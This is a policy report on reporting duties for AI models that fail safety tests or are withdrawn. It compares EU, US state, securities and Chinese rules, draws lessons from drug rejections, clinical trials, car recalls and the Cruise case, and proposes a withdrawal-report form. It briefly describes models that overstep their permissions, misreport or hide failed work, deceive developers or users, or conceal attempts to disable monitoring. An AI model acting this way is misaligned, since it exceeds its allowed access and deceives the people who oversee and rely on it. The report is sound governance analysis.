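| EU, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office; sometimes national authorities | No routine publication | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m |
| EU Code, model report | Placing a model on the market | By release, with updates | AI Office | Summary if necessary | No separate fine; the Act's fines may apply |
| EU, Article 20, once in force | High-risk system that breaks the Act | Immediately | Distributors and users; authorities if there is a risk | No routine publication | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m |
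| EU, Article 73, once effective | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Up to 15 days | National authorities | No routine publication | Set by member states |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Aggregated | Up to $1m |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Aggregated | Up to $1m, then $3m |
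| Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency agency and Attorney General | Aggregated; some reports exempt | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| The three states, internal use | Assessment of catastrophic risk | Usually quarterly | State agency | Confidential in California and New York | As above |
| The three states, transparency report | Deployment | By deployment | The public | Yes, with redactions | As above |
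| US securities law | Listed events; material information in periodic reports | 4 business days; quarterly or annually | SEC | Yes | Civil penalties; investors' damages |
| China | Illegal content; end of a registered service | Promptly; 20 working days | Regulators | Not routinely | Warnings, suspension or fines |

### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and the bills discussed since then are still proposals. The most relevant is the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation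 In The New Congress* (2026). A model that only misreports its work would probably not meet that standard.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. The original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The difference matters for failed models because the states' confidential summaries are the main way US officials might learn about internal use.

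The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and would let the department order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover similar incidents.

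Two other proposals come closer to requiring reports of the failures themselves. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, released on 7 October, would have developers disclose material safety risks and report failures of critical safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk in one of the listed categories, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would move the duty to report from the developer to evaluators, who have less reason to stay silent, but only for the most extreme risks.

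### A candidate that fails and stays inside the company

Suppose a large publicly listed developer tests a release candidate in early 2027 that is above all the computing thresholds. Like GPT-6.1 Astra, the model exceeds its permissions and misreports its work, so the developer cancels the launch. Employees keep using the model, and nobody has been hurt.

No state transparency report is due, because the developer has not deployed the model. The failed tests are also not a critical safety incident, at least if the developer designed them to elicit this behaviour. That exclusion does not apply if the model deceives the company during ordinary internal work. The developer would then have to decide whether the model was trying to subvert its controls and whether this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Concealing an attempt to disable monitoring might count as a critical safety incident,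 while leaving a failed task out of a report might not.

The law is less clear about a model that deceives its developer during a test of something other than deception, such as its hacking ability. The wording excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so this deception could be reportable if it increased catastrophic risk enough. A developer might argue that the exclusion covers anything that happens in a test, but that reading is further from the text.

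A state government would most likely learn of the failure from the developer's quarterly internal-use summaries. But the developer only has to report assessments of catastrophic risk, so it could leave out the cancelled launch if it had concluded that the model's faults did not bear on that risk. If its published framework promised a review before extensive internal use, the developer would break the law by skipping that review, even though it never released the model.

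The EU position is less certain. A recital, one of the Act's explanatory passages, suggests that the duties concerning models do not apply when a model is used only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Using a model to summarise the company's meetings might therefore be exempt, but using it to write the code for the company's public chatbot might not be.

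The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat further development by the same provider after one large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A failed candidate that shares a base model with a product already on sale in the EU may therefore legally be a new version of a released model. The developer would then have to consider whether the failure undermines the safety argument in its existing model report. This reading makes sense if the fault is in the base model, but much less if a single round of post-training introduced it.

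Under the Code, a signatory would also have to judge whether the systemic risk from continued use is acceptable. The risks covered include loss of control, so the developer would still have to consider the model's overstepping and deception after cancelling the launch.

Securities law might require a developer to disclose a model's cancellation if it materially affected expected revenue. But OpenAI was still privately held when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it did not have to file quarterly reports. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in effect at the time.

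### A model withdrawn after release

Now suppose the developer releases the model and withdraws it a month later, after users discover that it hides its failures. Again, nobody has been hurt.

The public should already have a transparency report from the launch, but neither SB 53 nor New York's reporting provisions require the developer to amend it or announce the withdrawal. The fault may not count as a critical safety incident either, because the definition covers deception "against the frontier developer". A model that deceives only customers isn't covered unless it causes one of the listed harms. California's law therefore seems to have allowed Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 without disclosing anything.

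In the EU, a signatory to the Code would have to update its model report if the fault undermined the original reasons for release. Article 55 requires an incident report only if someone suffers serious harm or another listed consequence occurs. A company that had built a high-risk system on the model would have its own duties under Article 20 once that article applies.

Investors are more likely to hear about the withdrawal of a model already on sale than about a cancelled launch, because the company may lose existing sales. A listed developer would have to discuss a material loss in its next periodic report. It might have to file a Form 8-K sooner if, for example, it concluded that it must write down an asset by a material amount.

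| Regime | Failed candidate, never released but used internally | Model withdrawn after release |
|---|---|---|
| California | No transparency report. Confidential internal-use summary, though **uncertain** whether it must mention the failure. Incident report only if the model deceives the developer outside a relevant test and catastrophic risk rises | Transparency report already due at launch. No separate withdrawal notice. **Uncertain** whether deceiving users can count as an incident |
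| New York | As in California, with 72 hours for any incident report | As in California, with 72 hours for any incident report |
| Illinois | Probably as in New York. **Uncertain** how far the annual audit, from 2028, would cover the failure | Probably as in New York. Audit reports must outlast the model by five years |
| EU AI Act | Notification of the computing threshold. No incident report without serious harm. **Uncertain** whether other duties cover internal use | Incident report only after a listed harm. The Commission can request withdrawal or recall |
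| EU Code, for signatories | Must judge whether continued use is acceptable. No new model report, but an update is possible if a released model has the same base: **uncertain** | Must update the model report if the reasons for release no longer hold |
| US securities law, if listed | Public disclosure only if material and a filing duty applies, or if silence would make another statement misleading: **uncertain** | The same test, but more likely to require disclosure |
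| China, if the service is registered there | Internal use alone is outside the Interim Measures | Cancel the filing within 20 working days if the service ends. Report illegal content |

A developer that brings back a withdrawn model must publish a new transparency report in the three states only if the returning version is substantially modified. Retraining the weights to remove the fault would probably qualify. Adding a filter around unchanged weights is harder to classify, because the laws define a frontier model by its training but leave developers to explain in their frameworks what counts as a substantial modification. A developer could therefore fix a product without changing the model enough to require another report.

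## Whether compulsory reporting works: theory and evidence from medicines and cars

Current law lets developers keep most failed evaluations private, so one obvious reform is to make them report every failure. Economists have raised two doubts about such requirements. Sellers may disclose enough without a law, and those who must publish whatever they find may stop looking for problems. Medicines and cars offer some evidence, because companies in both industries have faced reporting rules for decades.

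### When silence gives a seller away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how buyers can get the truth from sellers without a law requiring disclosure, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five companies have products worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each has tested its own product and can prove the result, but buyers cannot tell the products apart. If all five stay silent, buyers will pay the average, 60, so the companies with products worth 100 and 80 do better by publishing their results. The other three products are worth 40 on average, so the company whose product is worth 60 publishes too. The last two are worth 30 on average, so the company whose product is worth 40 also publishes. Buyers then infer from the last company's silence that its product is worth 20.

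In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that unravelling can stop early if buyers do not know whether the seller has a result to disclose, because a seller with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test. Buyers of AI models usually do not know this. If a system card has no results for a particular test of deception, the developer may have skipped the test or left out a result it disliked.

For market pressure to work, buyers also have to care about the fault. Customers will pay less for an agent that misreports its work, but they have no selfish reason to pay less for a model that could help someone else build a weapon. A high score on a hacking test might even attract some customers. Market pressure is therefore a poor way to get developers to disclose dangerous abilities, even if every customer knows which tests the developers ran.

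### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and is worth 100 if it is safe and 20 if it is not, so an untested one sells for 60. The law requires sellers to publish every test result. A seller that tests will get 100 half the time and 20 half the time, which averages 60. It would get the same without testing, so it has no reason to pay for a test. Buyers will not treat the lack of a published result as a bad sign, because under this law it means only that the seller has no result to publish.

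If disclosure is optional and buyers assume the worst about a silent seller, a product without a published result sells for 20. A seller that tests still gets 60 on average, so it would pay up to 40 for the test. If every seller tests, the safe ones publish and buyers can identify the unsafe ones by their silence. Requiring disclosure could therefore leave buyers with less information than they would have without the rule. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this argument in 1985.

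In practice only some sellers will test. If a share t of sellers test and buyers know that share, a product with no reported result sells for (60 − 50t)/(1 − t/2). A seller gains 50 minus half that price by testing.

| Share of sellers that test | Price of a silent product | Gain from testing, optional disclosure | Gain from testing, compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 47 | 27 | 0 |
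| 80% | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| 100% | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Optional disclosure gives sellers a reason to test even in the first row, because they can publish a good result and hide a bad one. But buyers can then overpay. In the second row, a seller that knows its product is unsafe gets 47 for something worth 20.

The gain from testing under compulsory disclosure is exactly zero only because the example is so simple. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) let sellers adjust their prices after learning how risky their products are. Testing then brings some profit under compulsory disclosure, though always less than under optional disclosure. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the seller's gain is half of what the information is worth to society, so sellers test too little. They conclude that either rule can be better, because compulsory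 disclosure makes better use of existing results while optional disclosure produces more of them. They found no simple condition for telling which effect is larger.

Sellers also have reasons to test besides impressing buyers. If the product costs 30 to make, a seller that learns it is unsafe can drop it and avoid a loss of 10, which makes testing worth 5 on average even under compulsory disclosure. An AI developer that can repair a faulty model, or that expects victims to sue, has more to gain from testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, buyers who expect full compensation do not care about the risk, so the two disclosure rules become equivalent if sellers pay for all the harm their products cause, which AI developers are far from doing.

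Any disclosure duty also depends on whether the authorities can find out what a company knows. Otherwise, a company with a bad result could claim that it never ran the test. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find out because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, but that a private auditor could not certify that a company had no result. An evaluator who works inside an AI developer and can read its test logs might come closer to being able to certify this.

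### Adding a duty to test

A law that requires sellers both to test their products and to publish the results removes the advantage of not knowing. Every product in the example then sells for either 100 or 20, and each seller gets 60 on average, minus the cost of the test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that requiring disclosure would clearly be right if the government could regulate testing perfectly.

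The difficulty with compulsory reporting is specifying the test. US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Suppose the law in the example lets the seller choose the test, and the seller picks one that misses half the unsafe products. If buyers know how weak the test is, a product that passes sells for about 73 and the seller still gets 60 on average, so it has no reason to pay for a better test. If buyers think the test catches every unsafe product, a product that passes sells for 100 and the seller gets 80 on average, so it earns more with a weak test than with a strong one.

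A duty to test AI models therefore has to cover the quality of the tests too. Held-out test cases chosen by an outside body would probably work better than tests written into law, because testing methods change quickly.

### What drug companies said about their refusals

Drug makers must run clinical trials before they can sell a new medicine in the United States. Publishing bad results should therefore do little to discourage the required trials, although it could still discourage optional ones. Until recently, companies could largely choose what to tell the public when the regulator rejected a medicine.

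When the FDA decides it cannot approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. Peter Lurie and five colleagues at the agency studied 61 of these letters, issued between August 2008 and June 2013. They split the letters into 687 statements about deficiencies and looked for each one in the company's press release, according to *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015).

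| In the FDA's letters | Also in the company's press release |
|---|---|
| All statements | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 30 of 191 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 22 of 150 (15%) |
| Calls for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Higher death rates among treated patients | 1 of 7 |

Press releases are too short to cover every point in a letter, but they should not leave out higher death rates. Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that what the companies stated was typically accurate but incomplete. One would expect this if the law punishes false statements more readily than omissions. OpenAI's public explanation for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been accurate but incomplete, since it named two faults but gave no failure rates.

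Companies disclosed even less about refusals at an earlier stage, when the FDA declines to review an application because it is missing essential information. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined all 103 refusal letters for selected types of application submitted from 2008 to 2017. Companies disclosed the existence of 16 letters and only 35 of the 644 reasons given, even counting partial mentions. By July 2019, 66 of the letters were still not public.

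Companies listed on US stock markets disclosed 14 of their 42 letters. Private companies disclosed one of 35, and the company that disclosed it was preparing to sell shares. Securities law probably explains much of this difference, but listed companies still left two-thirds of their letters undisclosed. Small companies disclosed 11 of 51 letters, compared with five of 51 for big companies. A single refusal matters more to investors if the company has few other products. An AI developer with many models on sale is more like the big drug companies, so a stock market listing alone may not make it much more open about failures.

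These results also fit Dye's explanation. Drug companies announce most of their applications, but outsiders could not tell whether one had been refused, so they could not treat a company's silence as bad news.

### Publishing the refusals

In July 2025 the FDA, citing Lurie's results, published more than 200 complete response letters. However, all the letters concerned drugs that the agency later approved, and most were already public, according to *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025).

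In a larger change that September, the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It would remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information but keep the companies' names. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, note that the public had never before had access to such letters for products that had not since been approved.

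Financial analysts think the policy has made companies more forthcoming. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* gives the example of Disc Medicine, which published its own letter when it announced a refusal. A company that misdescribes a letter now risks being caught, because people can read the letter itself. But Ritu Baral, one of these analysts, had not seen a formal quantitative study of the effect. Researchers could test this by repeating Lurie's comparison using letters issued since September 2025.

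Publication also lets companies learn from each other's failures. BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks* reports that analysts at the bank Jefferies reviewed the published letters and found manufacturing concerns behind more than half of the refusals. AI developers could learn from each other's failed safety evaluations in the same way.

The FDA has not applied the policy consistently. In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the agency to stop publishing the letters, calling the practice "unlawful", according to BioSpace's *FDA posts new rejection letters days after confirming pause*. The FDA paused publication that month. Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* reports that the petition listed letters from which the agency had failed to remove confidential information. The petitioner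 also wanted companies to have advance notice and ten days to object. In July the FDA confirmed the pause, then posted 14 more letters within days. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that publication seemed to have stopped again.

The FDA faced both a practical and a legal problem in publishing the letters. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner quoted in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, decided against publication because redacting confidential material would have taken too many staff, not because industry objected. The agency had also asked Congress for explicit authority to publish but did not have it when the petition arrived. A law on failed AI evaluations could avoid both problems by defining what a company may keep secret and requiring it to prepare a public version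 when it reports.

The FDA's reviewers had examined each application independently, so Lurie could check the companies' announcements against the agency's letters. The comparison with AI fails here because a developer that cancels a launch has usually designed the test, run it and written the announcement itself. Publishing the developer's internal report would be useful but would not provide an independent check.

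A rule that applies only to formal refusals would also miss companies that withdraw just before being refused. *New drug submissions in Canada* covers applications for 272 new active substances between December 2015 and the end of 2022. In 11 cases the company withdrew its application after Health Canada had found deficiencies that would have prevented approval, and the regulator generally gave the public few or no details. An AI developer could similarly cancel a model after discouraging early results, without running the final test that would trigger a report.

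### Clinical trials that stop early

Researchers who end a clinical trial early often don't tell even the ethics committee that approved it. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence, Characteristics, and Publication of Discontinued Randomized Trials*, followed 1,017 randomised trials that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. They searched the committees' files and the published literature, and surveyed investigators where the outcome was still unclear. After a median of 11.6 years, investigators had discontinued 253 of the trials (about 25%) and had told the ethics committee about only 96 of them.

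Investigators reported more often when they stopped a trial because of harm, but they still told the committees about only 13 of 24 such trials. Journals did not reliably fill the gap, since about 55% of discontinued trials remained unpublished, compared with 34% of completed ones. All nine trials stopped early for clear benefit led to a full journal article, but only 12 of the 24 stopped for harm did. Both groups are small, and the trials began before several countries tightened their rules on registering trials and reporting results.

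More recent studies suggest that registration has not solved the problem. *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* found publications for 7 of 57 discontinued trials and 65 of 82 completed ones. Registries also don't always record why a trial stopped. *Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials* found no explanation on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, for 53 of 112 discontinued trials. The researchers found email addresses for 27 of the 53 and got 10 replies.

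The reasons for stopping a trial matter because most discontinued trials are not evidence of danger. In Kasenda and colleagues' sample, 101 of the 253 discontinued trials stopped because they failed to recruit enough participants, which was the most common reason. AI developers also drop models for ordinary reasons, so a count of discontinued models would show little about safety without an explanation for each.

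Kasenda and colleagues could identify the missing trials only because investigators had submitted their plans to ethics committees before starting. Outsiders have no complete list of the safety evaluations an AI developer planned, so they cannot work out what share of the failures it reported. If developers had to register important safety evaluations before running them, outsiders would know which results to expect. An unexplained gap would then count against the developer, which would make the disclosure Grossman and Milgrom predicted more likely.

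### Deciding why a drug left the market

A medicine may disappear from pharmacies because it is dangerous or because too few people buy it. A US regulation, 21 CFR 314.161, provides a way to establish which. It applies when a company voluntarily stops selling an approved drug, and it requires the FDA to determine whether the company did so for reasons of safety or effectiveness. The agency may do this at any time, but it must do so in three situations:

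- before it approves a generic copy that relies on the withdrawn drug
- when it has already approved such copies
- when anyone petitions for a determination

A petitioner has to provide all its evidence about why the drug was withdrawn from sale. If the FDA finds that safety or effectiveness was the reason, it normally publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It also removes the drug from the list of products that generic manufacturers can copy, and can begin proceedings to suspend copies already on sale. The company can get the drug back on the list if the FDA later reverses its finding.

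A company's own explanation does not settle whether it withdrew a product for safety reasons, and two FDA decisions in 2013 show why this matters. Purdue Pharma and Endo had each replaced a strong opioid painkiller with a version meant to be harder to abuse. Companies usually have reason to play down safety problems, but these two stood to gain from a finding that their older versions were unsafe, since this would block generic copies. The FDA accepted Purdue's argument about the original OxyContin but rejected Endo's about Opana ER a month later. An AI developer that retires an expensive model could similarly present a commercial decision as caution.

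A published finding of this kind would help in cases such as Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google shelved for reasons that remain unclear. But the drug rule covers only FDA-approved products, and Gemini 3.5 Pro never reached the market. The FDA also holds trial data and side-effect reports for every approved drug, whereas an AI regulator would first have to obtain the developer's test results.

Demand to know why an AI model was withdrawn would also be weaker. Generic manufacturers want to know why a drug was withdrawn because the finding determines whether they can sell a copy. Nobody has the same commercial interest in a retired AI model, though customers using another model with the same base might want to know whether it is affected. An AI version of the rule should therefore let customers and researchers request a finding, and require one automatically for the most widely used models.

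### Reporting a defect in a car

Under 49 CFR 573.6, a vehicle manufacturer must report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, within five working days of determining that the defect exists. It must report what it knows by then and submit the missing information as it becomes available.

The report has to identify the affected vehicles, explain how the company decided which ones to include, and estimate what percentage of them have the defect. It also describes the defect, the risk and the planned remedy. Most unusually, it must include a chronology of the main events that led the company to determine that the defect existed, with a summary of warranty claims, field reports and other information, and the date the company received each. NHTSA publishes the reports, so anyone can see how long a company took to act on the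 first warnings.

The deadline's obvious weakness is that it begins with the company's own determination. General Motors (GM) told NHTSA in February 2014 about ignition switches that could slip out of position, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of its employees had known about problems with the switch for about a decade. GM admitted that it had missed the five-day deadline and paid a $35m civil penalty, the maximum at the time. NHTSA holds that a company cannot postpone the deadline by avoiding a decision, but the regulator still has to prove when the company should have known.

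AI developers could exploit the same weakness by classifying a bad result as inconclusive and ordering another test. They would have less room to delay if the deadline ran from the first result that breached a limit set in advance. A chronology of the tests would also show how many times a model had failed before it passed.

However, the car rule is not a precedent for reporting every failed release candidate, because it concerns products made for the public. The case for disclosure is stronger for those products, since people may already be at risk. A manufacturer that crashes a prototype on its own test track and then redesigns it does not have to file a defect report.

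Recalls also work differently for cars and AI models. A car maker can use registration records to find owners, but then has to persuade each one to bring in the car. An AI developer can replace every customer's version at once, unless it has published the weights.

### The Cruise robotaxi case

Cruise, a subsidiary of GM, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

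Cruise employees met NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate, concluded that the employees who attended knew or should have known about the dragging. They had planned to rely on a video of the crash to show what happened, and did not mention the dragging aloud. In several meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise showed journalists footage that ended before the taxi moved again.

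Cruise also had to file written reports under a standing NHTSA order, which required companies to report serious crashes involving automated vehicles within a day and to update the report ten days later. According to NHTSA's settlement with Cruise, neither of the first two reports mentioned the dragging.

The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency and then obtained the full video. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation by the company. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the DMV the complete video at their first meeting. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it filed a defect report under the rule for car makers and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month, and in December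 the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

Quinn Emanuel published its findings in January 2024, blaming poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise had intended to deceive regulators. That conclusion calls for some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation, but the account was damaging enough to Cruise to be credible in most respects.

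The penalties came later and were small.

| Date | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5m penalty, a plan for corrective action and extra reporting |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 fine; Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, in return for deferred prosecution |

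In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10bn on the company since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the crash was not the only reason, and GM might have stopped anyway. But the suspension had kept Cruise's driverless taxis off the road while its main rival, Waymo, continued to expand.

The three penalties total about $2.1m, or roughly 0.02% of what GM had spent, which a company could easily treat as a cost of doing business. Losing the permits was far more serious, and the DMV cited the incomplete account as one of its reasons for suspending them. This suggests that a reporting duty is much stronger if the authority that receives the reports can also stop the activity.

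The duty to report did not by itself produce an honest report. The authorities discovered the omission because there was a victim, a police investigation and a video that they could demand. A failed AI evaluation may leave only files on the developer's computers, and only the developer's employees may know which files to ask for. Regulators would need access to those files, and employees who point them to the right ones would need protection.

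They would also be unable to punish a misleading report by suspending a permit, the sanction that mattered most to Cruise, because AI developers in the United States do not need a permit to release a general-purpose model. California's maximum penalty for a violation of its AI law is also less than the penalty NHTSA alone obtained from Cruise.

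## What a public withdrawal report should contain

Most forms for reporting AI incidents are designed for systems that have harmed someone, which a model that fails before release usually has not. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared reporting schemes from governments and researchers and drafted their own form. Its compulsory fields include who the incident affected and what type of harm they suffered, but it has no field for the limit a model breached, the number of test runs or the other models built on the same base. A dangerous model that its developer stops before launch is much like a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some established high-risk industries collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

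Retiring a dataset raises some of the same problems as withdrawing a model. *Caring for Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) proposes a framework for deprecating datasets, which means telling people to stop using them, whether or not copies still exist. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the paper as further reading on its page about deprecated datasets. Under the framework, whoever deprecates a dataset considers the risks, reduces the disruption to users, offers a way to appeal, gives a timeline and sets rules for what happens to the data afterwards. The framework also calls for publishers to check whether new papers rely on deprecated data, and for a central archive to record each deprecation.

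An archive of withdrawal reports is useful because people can easily miss a notice. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that researchers sometimes keep using deprecated datasets, even in peer-reviewed papers, and recommends a standard report on a permanent page for each dataset. Open-weight models can also stay in use after they are withdrawn, so a website that hosts models could check each upload against a list of withdrawn ones. The timeline and the rules for later use matter more for a model that runs only on the developer's computers.

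*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) extends the idea to the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. It proposes letting government agencies or industry groups issue a deprecation notice when a test's creators have abandoned it. Outsiders could similarly file a report on an AI model that disappears from sale, but the developer has to report on release candidates because outsiders have never seen them.

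### Which events should require a report

Developers discard many checkpoints before a release, and publishing a report on each would make the important reports hard to find. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year and test 50 checkpoints for each release. If a fifth of the checkpoints fail a safety evaluation, a rule covering all of them would produce 400 reports a year, while a rule covering only the 40 release candidates would produce eight at the same failure rate. These figures are invented, but the narrower rule would also be better with any realistic ones.

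| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A named release candidate fails | Failures shortly before launch, even if a repair follows | Models that the developer never calls candidates |
| The developer formally decides not to release a model | Cancelled launches, whatever the stated reason | Indefinite delays; failures that the developer repairs before release |
| A model fails the same limit a second time | Faults that return after a repair | A single grave failure; repeat failures hidden by a change of limit |
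| Outside users lose access | Withdrawals and rollbacks, which outsiders can see | Models that were never released |

GPT-6.1 Astra would have required a report as a failed candidate and as a cancelled launch, but not as a loss of access, because no customer had it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it failed the same limit twice. For Claude Fable 5, only the loss of access would have counted. A rule therefore needs more than one trigger, and a workable proposal is to require a report when:

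- a developer cancels the release of a candidate that has failed a limit, or delays it by more than 30 days
- models from the same base fail the same limit twice, with an attempted repair in between
- outside users lose access to a model, unless the developer announced its retirement at least 60 days ahead and the model has no failed limit on record
- a developer suspends releases of a whole class of models on safety grounds, as Anthropic did in November 2026

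The rule also has to define a release candidate by what the developer does with the model. Otherwise, the developer could avoid a report by calling the model something else. A checkpoint would count once the developer had run final safety tests on it, set a launch date for it or given it to customers to try.

A single failure can be serious even if it takes only a week to repair. A developer should tell the regulator about any candidate that breaches a limit on catastrophic harm, but needs to tell the public only if one of the other triggers also applies.

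### Eleven fields and the reasons for them

| Field | What the developer should state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model and family | Product name, checkpoint identifier and model family | One set of weights can have two names, and one name can cover several versions |
| Action | Delay, restriction, withholding, withdrawal or discontinuation, with the date | "Shelved" could mean several of these |
| Evaluation and limit | What the test measured, the configuration tested, the limit and when the developer set it | A developer can choose a limit to suit a result it has already seen |
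| Result | Number of runs, number of failures and range of uncertainty | Readers need to tell a narrow failure from a gross one |
| Attempts and repairs | Every test against this limit, the suspected cause and each repair | Repeated tests make a false pass more likely |
| Chronology | First warning, first failed test, decision and notices | Readers can see how long the developer took to act |
| Decision and dissent | Who decided, by role; serious objections and the reply to them | People with a stake in the model may have overruled safety staff |
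| Remaining use | Internal use, partners' access, customers' copies and training on the model's outputs | Withholding a model need not end its use |
| Shared base | Other models from the same base, with their results on the failed test | They may have the same fault |
| Outside confirmation | Who repeated the test, with what access and at whose expense | The developer is otherwise judging its own model |
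| Conditions for return | The test, limit and number of clean runs required | Outsiders can then check a claim that the fault is gone |

A withdrawal report should give the number of test runs as well as the failure rate, because readers can't judge the strength of the evidence from the rate alone. Suppose the limit is 5% and a model oversteps its permissions in 12 of 200 runs. The measured rate is 6%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 3.5% to 10.2%, so the true rate could easily be within the limit. If the model oversteps in 120 of 2,000 runs, the measured rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 5.0% to 7.1%. The model fails in both cases, but the larger test gives much stronger evidence that the failure was not due to chance.

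A public withdrawal report should name the exact model and system version, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends for incident reports. Under its proposal, developers would also keep a change log for each new version, including the training data, feedback and learning methods behind the update. The public report can omit this log if investigators can request it.

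The withdrawal report form should have separate entries for the date outside access ended and the date routine internal use ended, because a single "date of withdrawal" could mean either. Sidhu and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the European Commission's form for serious incidents, which includes an "end date" without defining it. That could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

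Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark uncertain entries as known, estimated or unknown, which lets a developer file quickly without pretending to know everything. Withdrawal reports need a fourth mark, "withheld", with a reason. Otherwise readers could not tell a hidden result from a test the developer never ran.

OpenAI already publishes something similar. On 16 September 2026, 12 days before it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework starts from particular instances of misbehaviour. A withdrawal report also has to cover what the developer did next and what it still uses, because it starts from a decision about a model.

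### Proposed tiers and deadlines

Regulators, customers and the public need different amounts of detail at different times. The deadlines below are proposals, and no current law requires them after a failed evaluation.

| Recipient | First notice | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 72 hours after a trigger; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 30 days, then updates until the case closes |
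| Affected customers | Before or at the moment access ends; 5 working days if another model they use may have the fault | 30 days, with advice on checking earlier work |
| Public | 5 working days: the model, the action, the type of fault and what remains in use | 30 days: all 11 fields, with every omission marked |

The regulator's first deadlines match those for safety incidents in New York and Illinois, so large developers will need a procedure for meeting them anyway. The five-working-day deadline comes from the rule for car defects. The thirty-day deadline is an estimate of how long a developer needs to repeat the test and look for a cause. If a complicated fault takes longer to trace, the developer can mark the cause as unknown and add it later.

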